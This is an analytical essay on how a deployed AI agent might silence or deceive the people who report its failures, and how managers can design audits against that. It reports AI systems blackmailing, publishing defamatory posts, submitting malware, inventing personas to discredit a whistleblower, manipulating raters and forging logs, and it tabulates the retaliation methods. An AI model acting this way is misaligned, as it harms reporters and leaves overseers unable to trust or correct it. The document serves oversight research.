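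If a manager audits only the nights that the agent marks as doubtful, the agent has a reason to mark none. Choosing some audits at random avoids this, and also means that an audit doesn't necessarily indicate that an engineer complained.

### When people and records disagree

The engineer's reports can serve as another record if she has a source besides the log. If she only repeats what the log shows, the manager has two copies of the same record. If she also restores files herself or hears from customers, the manager can compare her reports with the log to detect a false log or missing reports.

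People catch some of agents' false reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 real coding-agent sessions, in which most of the visible resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. But according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), that study identified reporting problems through developers' objections, so it would not have counted a false report that convinced the developer. Tang and colleagues recommend tying status reports to the commands an agent ran, the changes it made and the resulting state of the system.

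The manager can't conclude much from a single mismatch at the backup company. If the log shows a failure that the engineer didn't report, the omission may be innocent. If she reports a failure and the log shows a pass, the log may be false, the test may be too narrow, or she may be wrong. A deep audit of that night's backup can usually settle which account is right.

A gap that persists is more informative. Suppose the engineer used to report nine logged failures in ten, and then reports only one of the next five. If her habits hadn't changed, the chance of so few reports would be

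5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,200. Something has probably changed, but the figure can't distinguish a threat from a heavier workload. It would help to look at which failures she leaves out. A heavier workload should thin out her reports of all kinds, whereas fear of the agent should mainly affect reports that blame it. If she still mentions every faulty disk but no longer mentions the agent's mistakes, the manager has good reason to ask her about it somewhere the agent can't listen.

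The gap can also close because an agent has both forged the log and silenced the engineer. The manager then sees a passing log and no complaint, as he would after a good backup. Unless a customer asks for a lost file, he may not find out until a random audit covers one of those nights.

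## How an agent can act against a person who reports it

Suppose the backup agent leaves the error in Tuesday's log. The manager will hear of the failure unless something stops the engineer or her report. The agent could keep her from noticing the error, persuade her not to worry about it, reward her for staying silent, frighten her, discredit her with the manager, or intercept her message to him.

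### What each form needs and leaves behind

| Form | At the backup company | What the agent needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping facts from her | The morning summary covers disk space and speed but omits the failed copy | An engineer who relies on its summaries | A summary that doesn't match the log |
| Persuading her | It argues that errors like this one clear themselves by the next night | A way to message her and some idea of what she would believe | Messages whose claims someone can check |
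| Offering a benefit | It takes over a tedious job of hers if she lets the failure pass | Something she wants that it can give or withhold | The offer, and a favour with no other explanation |
| Threatening her | It says it will send her private e-mails to her family if she reports | Contact, something she fears and the means to carry it out | The threat, and a record of the search through her e-mail |
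| Damaging her reputation | It tells the manager that she has misread test results for months | An audience, but no contact with her | The accusation, though perhaps not its author |
| Cutting her off | It sets the manager's mailbox to file her messages unread | Permission to change accounts or mail rules | Changed settings, and a sent message that nobody answered |

An agent needs private information mostly for threats. It can make up an accusation or set up a mail rule without knowing anything private about the engineer. Keeping the agent out of personnel files and private e-mail would therefore make blackmail much harder but do little to prevent false accusations or mail rules.

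A trace is also useful only if someone notices it and is willing to show it. An engineer who accepted a favour has a reason to hide the offer. One who received a threat can prove it by forwarding the message, but doing so may cause the threat to be carried out. If the agent has intercepted her e-mails to the manager, she may not suspect anything until she asks him in person why he never replied.

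### Learning to please the person who rates the work

An agent can learn to persuade and flatter people without aiming to silence them, because training on their ratings rewards whatever pleases them. In the experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, where a model learned to hide failed bookings, models also learned to identify and manipulate susceptible users while behaving properly with everyone else. This happened even when only 2 per cent of simulated users were susceptible.

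Such selective behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If fifty engineers rate the backup agent, it might learn to soothe the one who dislikes conflict and report failures plainly to the other forty-nine. If that engineer accounts for 2 per cent of conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of theirs.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, further safety training and using another language model to filter bad replies out of the training data. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others. Sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead, much as the REALab agent learned to evade its tampering detector.

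A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, although a few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

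Flattering someone is different from pressuring them to hide a failure, and the simulated users of 2024 were language models. But if the backup company trains its agent on the engineer's ratings, it should be careful about taking high ratings as a sign that she has no complaints.

### Blackmail in a constructed test

Most of what researchers know about threats comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best-known scenario, a model handled e-mail for a fictional company and had instructions to promote American competitiveness. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair, but nobody told it to use this information.

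The researchers ran a text version of the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the company's goals, they almost never blackmailed the executive.

An obvious objection is that the scenario supplied everything needed for blackmail. The mailbox contained a secret, a deadline and the victim's address, and the story left few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Scott Shambaugh, a software developer whom an agent attacked in 2026, notes that Anthropic called its own scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. A reader of his blog dismissed such experiments as advertisements disguised as research, saying that the researchers prompt a model to misbehave and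 give it the information it needs to do so.

The complaint about the information is fair, but the one about prompting is weaker, because a goal and a threat of replacement are not an instruction to blackmail, and a company might give its own agent both. The 96 per cent figure describes what Claude Opus 4 did when all the conditions were present. It doesn't show how often a real backup agent would threaten an engineer, since that also depends on how often real mailboxes contain such material.

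It is also unclear whether the models took the story to be real. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test. This may mean that tests underestimate the danger, because a model behaves better when it suspects one. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, and it may have been less likely to mention a test once it had settled on blackmail.

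*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer frontier models failing in other ways, by sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Coaching presumably pushes a reporter towards speaking rather than silence. That is also a problem for a manager who wants to hear what the engineer herself thinks.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

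In February 2026 an agent attacked the reputation of Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts the case in several posts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun. The project required a human to take part in every contribution and understand it, and had set this task aside for beginners.

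The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an AI agent unattended on their own computer. After the rejection, it researched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, attacking him by name. According to the post, he had refused the code out of insecurity, prejudice and a wish to protect "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

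The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having anyway. But it did persuade some readers. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh happened to see took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He was unusually well placed to respond, because he recognised the author as an AI agent and could spend hours that day writing a reply. An engineer who thinks that a hostile stranger is investigating her might well react differently.

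How far the agent acted alone is still disputed. Activity data from GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code, show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was operating autonomously at the time. But the timing doesn't rule out that a person gave the agent a short instruction and it then did all the research and writing.

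The operator then came forward anonymously, described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and reported sending it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, though the denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. After hearing that the attack had been badly received, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the attack.

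The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when the agent was right, but also one not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw allows agents to edit this file, and the operator couldn't say when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have added that line itself.

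Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are informed guesses. Nobody has released logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub or can verify that the operator's account or the personality file is genuine. The operator also had reason to play down any involvement.

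Shambaugh was a gatekeeper who refused some code. He hadn't discovered misconduct, and the agent had no failure to hide from an overseer. The case is therefore poor evidence that agents will retaliate against people who report them, but much better evidence about what such retaliation would require. The agent needed only a public work history, a blog and a few hours, with no secret information and no private channel to its target. The same would have been enough if an operator had ordered the attack.

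### A true warning and two false accounts

Five months later, an agent contradicted someone who had correctly reported what it was doing. The agent was in a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI had asked agents to find protected data in a cyber range, a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

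AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 separate incidents.

In that run, Mythos 5 was looking for a way into the simulated network and wrongly concluded that a public software project called myNetwork would provide one. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) traces the mistake to the developer's e-mail address, which used a domain the agent had also found in its test environment. The agent opened a GitHub account as "miraholt31" and submitted a code change containing hidden malware.

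Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) identified him and checked his story against archived messages. The agent insisted that its code was harmless and altered the submission to remove the evidence. It also used a second account, under the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, to claim that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

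The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical report, including a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal, so that it would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

The messages combined persuasion with an attack on Demir's credibility, telling him that he was mistaken and telling the maintainer not to believe him. They partly worked. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked it with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The maintainer refused the code for security reasons.

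The agent had also e-mailed the developers under false names and tried to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Demir comes closer than Shambaugh to being a reporter in the full sense, because he knew something true about the agent's conduct and told the maintainer, who could act on it, though only by refusing the code. AISI had the power to stop the agent, but Demir didn't know that AISI was involved, or even that he was arguing with an AI. AISI found out because its security tools detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. SC Media adds that agents in the tests also used it to help set up fake accounts, so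 the effort of inventing people seems to have helped expose the agent.

AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid the open internet or social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack). In some runs, the agent had the wrong instructions and so believed that the task had no permitted solution, but AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

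Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules and didn't break any. This may well be right about the wording, but it wouldn't reassure a company much, because the backup agent's instructions probably don't forbid making up a German engineer either.

Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. In a later statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company stressed that the model had intentionally been run without cyber safeguards and with internet access provided by AISI. It attributed this case and a separate one to a failure of operational security and to the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

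### When the agent decides that the person isn't real

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have attacked them only because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI in simulation. They inserted up to 16 statements into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malware. The statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

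After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Loopholes can't easily explain those three runs, but the order appeared in the model's notes, where it may carry less weight than an instruction from a user.

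Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. So if a company wants to know whether its backup agent would threaten an engineer, it can't just ask the agent whether threats are acceptable. The company would have to watch what the agent does partway through a long task that is going badly.

Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. It cited a file that developers commonly add to a project when they use Claude as a coding assistant in 90 per cent of its answers to a direct question, and the maintainer's public mention of AI tools in 83 per cent. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded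 whatever conclusions helped complete tasks, though they say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

In the blackmail experiments, models behaved better when they suspected a test, but here the belief that the victim was fictional served as a justification for continuing. Thinking that researchers are checking its conduct gives a model a reason to behave well, whereas thinking that the people around it are not real removes one. The second belief also arises outside tests. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, reports a 0.76 per cent rate of simulation awareness in internal deployment traffic.

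Such beliefs can also mislead an overseer. If the backup agent wrote that the engineer's complaint was obviously part of a drill, a monitor reading its reasoning might see nothing wrong with discrediting her. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's separate incidents because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six ranged from 0 to 8 per cent, with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 at 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 at zero. These figures measure attacks on outsiders, many of whom never reported anything. The newer Anthropic models also recognised far more often that they might be in an alignment test, so the researchers can't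 tell whether the models have improved or have become better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also difficult to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tools were returning made-up results.

The models also differed in why they held back. Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models mainly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. When Mythos 5 gave up, it did so mostly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to get an e-mail account or pass GitHub's test for keeping out bots. With a model like that, the engineer's safety may depend less on the model's judgement than on which accounts, mailboxes and outlets it can reach.

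## Whether people are easier to influence than sensors and logs

Whether people are easier to influence than logs depends on access, how much effort an attempt takes, whether anyone notices it, whether a trick that works once will work elsewhere, and how the person or log recovers afterward. People are easier to reach, since any agent that works with them can send them messages but needs permission to edit a protected log.

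| | The engineer | The log or restore test |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to send her messages | Permission to write to it, or a flaw that gives permission |
| Cost of an attempt | A few cents for a message written for her | Almost nothing with write access, perhaps a great deal without it |
| Chance that someone notices | She may report the attempt | Low, unless someone compares or monitors the records |
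| Transfer to other targets | The next person may react differently | The same edit works on every identical copy |
| Recovery | A false belief may fade by itself | None until someone finds the change, then quick |

### What phishing trials measure

Phishing e-mails pose as legitimate messages to get people to click a link or give away a password. Trials of them show how people react to unexpected messages. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Given only an e-mail address, the study's software searched the web, read the first five results, wrote a short profile of the person and composed a message to match.

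The automated messages had a click rate of 10.0 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for generic phishing and 24.2 per cent for messages personalised by hand. They cost about three cents each. They worked best on people with a low to medium amount of public information, so an engineer with a modest online presence could still be vulnerable.

In a smaller trial, click rates were much higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of people clicked on fully automated messages, the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent in the control group. The trial split 101 participants into four groups of only about 25, so the margin of error on the 54 per cent is roughly 20 points either way. Click rates evidently depend a great deal on the setting, since Help Net Security's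 *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives medians of 1.4 per cent for companies' e-mail simulations and 2 per cent for their phone simulations.

These rates don't measure the chance of silencing a witness. Clicking a link takes a second, and the person who clicks usually doesn't know that anything is at stake. An attacker who wants a password also needs only one person to reveal it, whereas an agent that wants to hide a failure needs everyone who noticed it to stay quiet. If ten people each have a 10 per cent chance of falling for a message, independently of each other, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion.

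Phishing may therefore be a greater danger to the log than to the engineer's report. If one administrator gives away a password that opens the log, the agent can rewrite the log without persuading anyone else. Two of the researchers on the university trial work at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, which passes on their advice to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit the damage. At the backup company, this would mean that no single account could alter the log.

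### Changing an opinion

An agent has more scope to influence someone in a conversation than in a single e-mail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

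The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than that. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

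The advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A company could plausibly make its backup agent less persuasive by limiting how much it can write to the engineer, though nobody seems to have tested this in a workplace.

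The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05).

But these were paid volunteers discussing policies with a stranger, and no single observation could have proved them right, whereas the engineer has seen a failed restore test. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This suggests that the engineer's knowledge would help her, but the difference was small.

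### Talking people out of what they know

Factual questions are closer to the engineer's position. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss some of them with an AI adviser. In one experiment, the last discussion was about the correct answer each student was most confident in, at 95 per cent on average. The adviser argued for the wrong answer and persuaded the student in 42 per cent of these conversations. A hint that named the wrong answer without arguing for it succeeded only 17 per cent of the time.

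The adviser's record mattered only if students could see it. Before the last question, each student had discussed four other questions with an adviser that was either always right or always wrong. The table shows how often the adviser then talked students out of a correct answer.

| Adviser's earlier answers | Students learned the correct answers after each conversation | Students didn't |
|---|---|---|
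| All correct | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, students apparently couldn't tell a consistently wrong adviser from a consistently right one. An engineer gets this feedback when she restores files herself, but not when she only reads the agent's summaries.

But feedback also produced the worst figure in the table. A backup agent that has done honest work for months, and whose claims the engineer has checked, is like the adviser with four correct answers. The engineer may be least likely to doubt the agent when it does mislead her, so random checks need to continue after it has earned her trust.

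In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that students who noticed frequent errors couldn't tell whether the adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them. An engineer in the same position might tell her manager that the agent is unreliable without mentioning that it might be deceiving her. The report would still be useful, since her manager could investigate either way.

An agent can also suppress a report by removing the doubt that would have prompted it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films and always let them decline to answer. They deliberately used a model that was nearly always wrong about these details. In the first study, people declined 36 per cent of the time without AI advice and 6 per cent when they could ask for it. In a later study,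 access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

Paying people ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten for a wrong one helped only a little. Advice also affected people who hadn't asked for it. When it appeared automatically, with no money at stake, they declined to answer 1 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent without it. This matters at the backup company because it helps a manager to hear an engineer say "I'm not sure last night's copy worked". If the engineer finds a confident summary in her inbox each morning, she might never say it.

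All these experiments are about what people believe, and no participant was asked to keep quiet about something they still believed. The results suggest that an agent could convince the engineer that the backup is fine, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could frighten her into hiding a failure she is sure of.

### Who notices the attempt

A person can report an attempt to influence her even after it has worked, whereas a restore test that an agent has rewritten will go on recording passes. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed employees who could report suspicious e-mails with a button, and found that only 6 per cent of those who did the dangerous thing a test e-mail asked for reported the e-mail immediately afterwards.

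Employees were also fairly good at spotting such messages. Of those who reported anything, more than 60 per cent were right in at least 80 per cent of their reports. Between 13 and 22 per cent were always wrong, depending on whether ordinary spam counts as a correct report, but most of them had reported only one e-mail. The study recommends encouraging people to report when in doubt and using an automatic filter for a first check. A manager could similarly have a spare machine test any backup an engineer doubts.

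The risk of exposure grows with each person the agent approaches. If five engineers know of a failure and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting an attempt to influence them, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. The risk does not build up in this way for an agent that edits a single log file.

People also notice things that no sensor was built to detect. The student who caught malware during AISI's test wasn't involved in the test, and no instrument had alerted him to the malware. An engineer may find it odd that a backup agent requests her holiday dates, which no restore test would check.

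Conferring with colleagues helps less reliably. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, which some trusted too much and others too little. The strongest teams weren't the best at using that help. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5 per cent of the time. Engineers who compare notes in a chat channel where the backup agent also posts may become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

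### How far one success goes, and how long it lasts

Suppose the company has 200 servers that all run the same restore test. An agent that finds a way to fool the test on one can probably fool it on all of them. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) shows that one bad setting can make an automatic check fail almost everywhere. It tested AI agents that screen e-mail for phishing, and under some standing instructions, chosen to defeat them, they failed more than 97 per cent of the time. The paper cites failure rates of roughly 9 to 20 per cent for people in controlled simulations. This compares a worst case for machines with an ordinary case for people, so it doesn't prove that people are better at screening e-mail.

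Persuasion also transfers from one person to another, but less completely. The AI systems in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues outdid human persuaders on all ten policies. Even so, only 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. An agent trying to keep a whole team quiet would still have to deal with the people it failed to persuade.

An AI's influence on people may also wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A forged log entry doesn't fade like this. But temporary influence can still cause lasting harm, since a customer may need the missing backup next week and an engineer can't recover it by changing her mind months later.

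Once someone discovers the problem, repairing a log is usually easier than undoing the influence on a person. An administrator can reinstall the original restore test in minutes and check that it works, but has no similar way to check that an engineer has stopped believing or fearing the agent.

### When each channel is the weaker one

A lone engineer is probably easier to influence than a protected log if the agent knows who she is, can message her freely and writes the summaries she relies on, assuming it doesn't also write the log's entries. She is even easier to influence if she never restores a file herself.

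Several engineers are a stronger safeguard than an instrument the agent can write to, provided they learn about failures in different ways. An unchecked adviser that was always wrong talked students out of correct answers 48 per cent of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent has the same chance of persuading an engineer that a failed backup is fine, and a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a protected log.

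| What the manager relies on | Chance that the agent hides a failure |
|---|---|
| A log the agent can edit | Nearly 100% |
| One engineer | 48% |
| Three engineers with separate sources | 0.48³ ≈ 11% |
| A protected log | 1% |

The 1 per cent is invented, and the 48 per cent comes from students who had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Threats could make the figures for engineers better or worse. The order of the rows is more believable than the numbers, but it can change too. If all three engineers rely on the same summary from the agent, the 11 per cent would rise towards 48. If the restore test loads only one table, an engineer who tries to open a customer's invoice may be the only one to find out that the rest is missing.

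## Why reports can stop without any visible retaliation

Engineers can make up for a weak log only if they report what they know. An engineer may keep quiet because she expects the backup agent to harm her if she speaks, even though it has never harmed anyone. A chilling effect is a loss of reports caused by expected retaliation, whether or not any occurs. A manager who counts punished reporters may therefore find the fewest where people are most afraid to report.

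Chassang and Padró i Miquel model this effect as a game in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), later published in a journal as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). They were writing about corrupt officials, not software, but their main result applies to any overseer who depends on reports. If he acts on them too faithfully, he may stop receiving them.

### Three players and two investigation rates

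The game has a principal, an agent and a monitor, who correspond to the manager, the backup agent and the engineer. The monitor always sees whether the agent has misbehaved and decides whether to accuse it, but she has no proof to offer. The principal can then investigate, which at the backup company might mean restoring all of last night's copy.

The agent doesn't see what the monitor told the principal. It sees only whether an investigation occurs, so it can only make retaliation depend on that. The players move in this order:

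1. The principal commits to two investigation rates. He will investigate with probability σ₁ after an accusation and σ₀ after none.
2. The agent decides whether to misbehave, and commits to harming the monitor by an amount *r* if an investigation follows.
3. The monitor sees what the agent did, and accuses it or stays silent.
4. The principal investigates at the rate he announced. If there is an investigation, the agent carries out its threat.

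The ratio λ = σ₁ ÷ σ₀ measures how much an investigation reveals about the monitor's message. If λ is 20, an investigation is twenty times as likely after an accusation as after silence. If λ is 1, an investigation is equally likely either way, so it reveals nothing about her message, but the principal is also ignoring her.

### Why acting on every accusation fails

Investigating every accusation and nothing else would be the best policy if the monitor always reported the truth, because every guilty agent would face an investigation and no honest one would.

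The same policy fails completely when the evidence comes from a person. An investigation proves that she spoke, so the agent can threaten her with a harm larger than anything she would gain by speaking. She stays silent, and no investigation follows. Because the agent never has to carry out the threat, it loses nothing, even if retaliating would have badly hurt its own interests. The manager sees no complaints and no reprisals, exactly as he would with an honest agent.

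The agent has promised to punish the engineer whenever an investigation occurs. Occasional investigations without an accusation make this threat more burdensome for the agent, because it will sometimes have to punish her even though she kept quiet. Her silence also protects her less. She gains plausible deniability, because she can credibly say that an investigation may have had another cause.

### A worked example

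Chassang and Padró i Miquel plot one case with the following payoffs. The agent gains 5 from misconduct and loses 10 if investigated while guilty, but an honest agent loses nothing from an investigation. When a guilty agent is investigated, the monitor gains 4 if she accused the agent and 1 if she didn't. She loses 2 if the principal investigates an honest agent, so she has no reason to accuse one. The agent loses 20*r* if it harms her by *r*.

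The paper doesn't print the threshold or the best rates for this case, but they can be derived from its formulas. A monitor who has seen misconduct stays silent if

σ₁(4 − *r*) < σ₀(1 − *r*), or equivalently *r* > (4λ − 1) ÷ (λ − 1).

A guilty agent can let her report, which costs it 10σ₁ on average. It can also silence her, which costs σ₀(10 + 20*r*), because an investigation may come anyway and it must then carry out the threat. Putting in the smallest threat that works and dividing by σ₀, silencing her is cheaper when

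10λ > 10 + 20(4λ − 1) ÷ (λ − 1).

This simplifies to λ² − 10λ + 3 > 0. The boundary is the root of λ² − 10λ + 3 above 1, which is 5 + √22, or about 9.69.

The principal wants to prevent misconduct with as few needless investigations as possible. Being reported must cost the agent at least the 5 it gains from misconduct, so 10σ₁ = 5 and σ₁ = 0.5. Dividing σ₁ by 9.69 gives σ₀ ≈ 0.052. The best policy investigates 50 per cent of accusations and about 5.2 per cent of non-accusations. Silencing the monitor would take a threat of about 4.35, which would cost the agent 87 to carry out. The expected cost of misconduct with that threat is 0.052 × (10 + 87), or about 5, so the agent doesn't come out ahead that way either.

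The table applies the same formulas to other policies.

| Rate after an accusation | Rate after none | Cheapest course for a guilty agent | Expected cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Silence her | 0 | Misconduct, no reports |
| 100% | 2% | Silence her | 1.8 | Misconduct, no reports |
| 40% | 10% | Let her report | 4 | Misconduct, with reports |
| 60% | 15% | Let her report | 6 | No misconduct, no reports |
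| 50% | 5.2% | Either | 5 | No misconduct, no reports |
| 100% | 5.4% | Silence her | 5 | No misconduct, no reports |

Ignoring half of all accusations would be hard to defend to an engineer who had taken a risk by making one. The policy in the last row is probably better for a real company. It investigates every accusation, and for a nightly job it adds less than one random restore a year to the 19 or so that the best policy needs. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also suggest considering only policies that investigate all accusations, so that nobody can suspect a government of protecting the corrupt. But λ rises to almost 19, so an agent that misbehaved anyway, perhaps by miscalculating, would be better off silencing the engineer than letting her report.

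Even the best policy provides fairly little deniability. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that an accusation had been made would be 91 per cent sure of it after seeing an investigation. In this example, the policy works mainly because retaliating does the agent so much harm.

### What a count of reports can show

Three of the six policies prevent misconduct, and two others produce misconduct that nobody reports. The manager receives no accusations under any of these five, so he can't tell from silence alone whether the agent is behaving properly. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove a more general result for a large population of agents and monitors with unknown motives. Under any single policy that sometimes investigates after an accusation and sometimes investigates without one, a given rate of accusations is consistent with any rate of misconduct from zero to 100 per cent.

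A study of eBay found that 99.1 per cent of feedback was positive. Buyers and sellers could retaliate against each other's ratings, so the figure may have been a poor measure of how satisfied they were.

Comparing two policies can reveal more if the overseer raises both investigation rates by the same factor. λ then stays the same, and so does the agent's cheapest way of influencing the monitor. An agent whose conduct doesn't change will therefore prompt the same message from the monitor. With λ fixed, more frequent investigations can reduce misconduct but not increase it, so the change in the number of accusations is a lower bound on how much misconduct has stopped.

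For example, suppose a company runs backup agents at 200 sites, each with its own engineer. It investigates 20 per cent of the sites that report an accusation and 4 per cent of those that don't, and it receives accusations from 60 sites. It then triples both rates, to 60 and 12 per cent, and accusations fall to 24 sites. At least 36 agents must have been misbehaving before the change and be behaving properly now. The other 164 could be behaving properly or not.

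A manager should therefore lower λ until people are willing to complain, then raise both rates together until complaints fall. In the table, the second step is the move from 40 and 10 per cent to 60 and 15 per cent. If nobody dares to use the existing policy, the manager should expect complaints to rise at first, and shouldn't take the rise as evidence that conduct has got worse.

A change in British accounting oversight looks like this first step. Until about 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated companies' accounts only when it received a credible complaint. It then began examining 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. An auditor could now complain about a client without an investigation revealing that she had done so. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this a suggestive anecdote,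 because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

### When random investigations backfire

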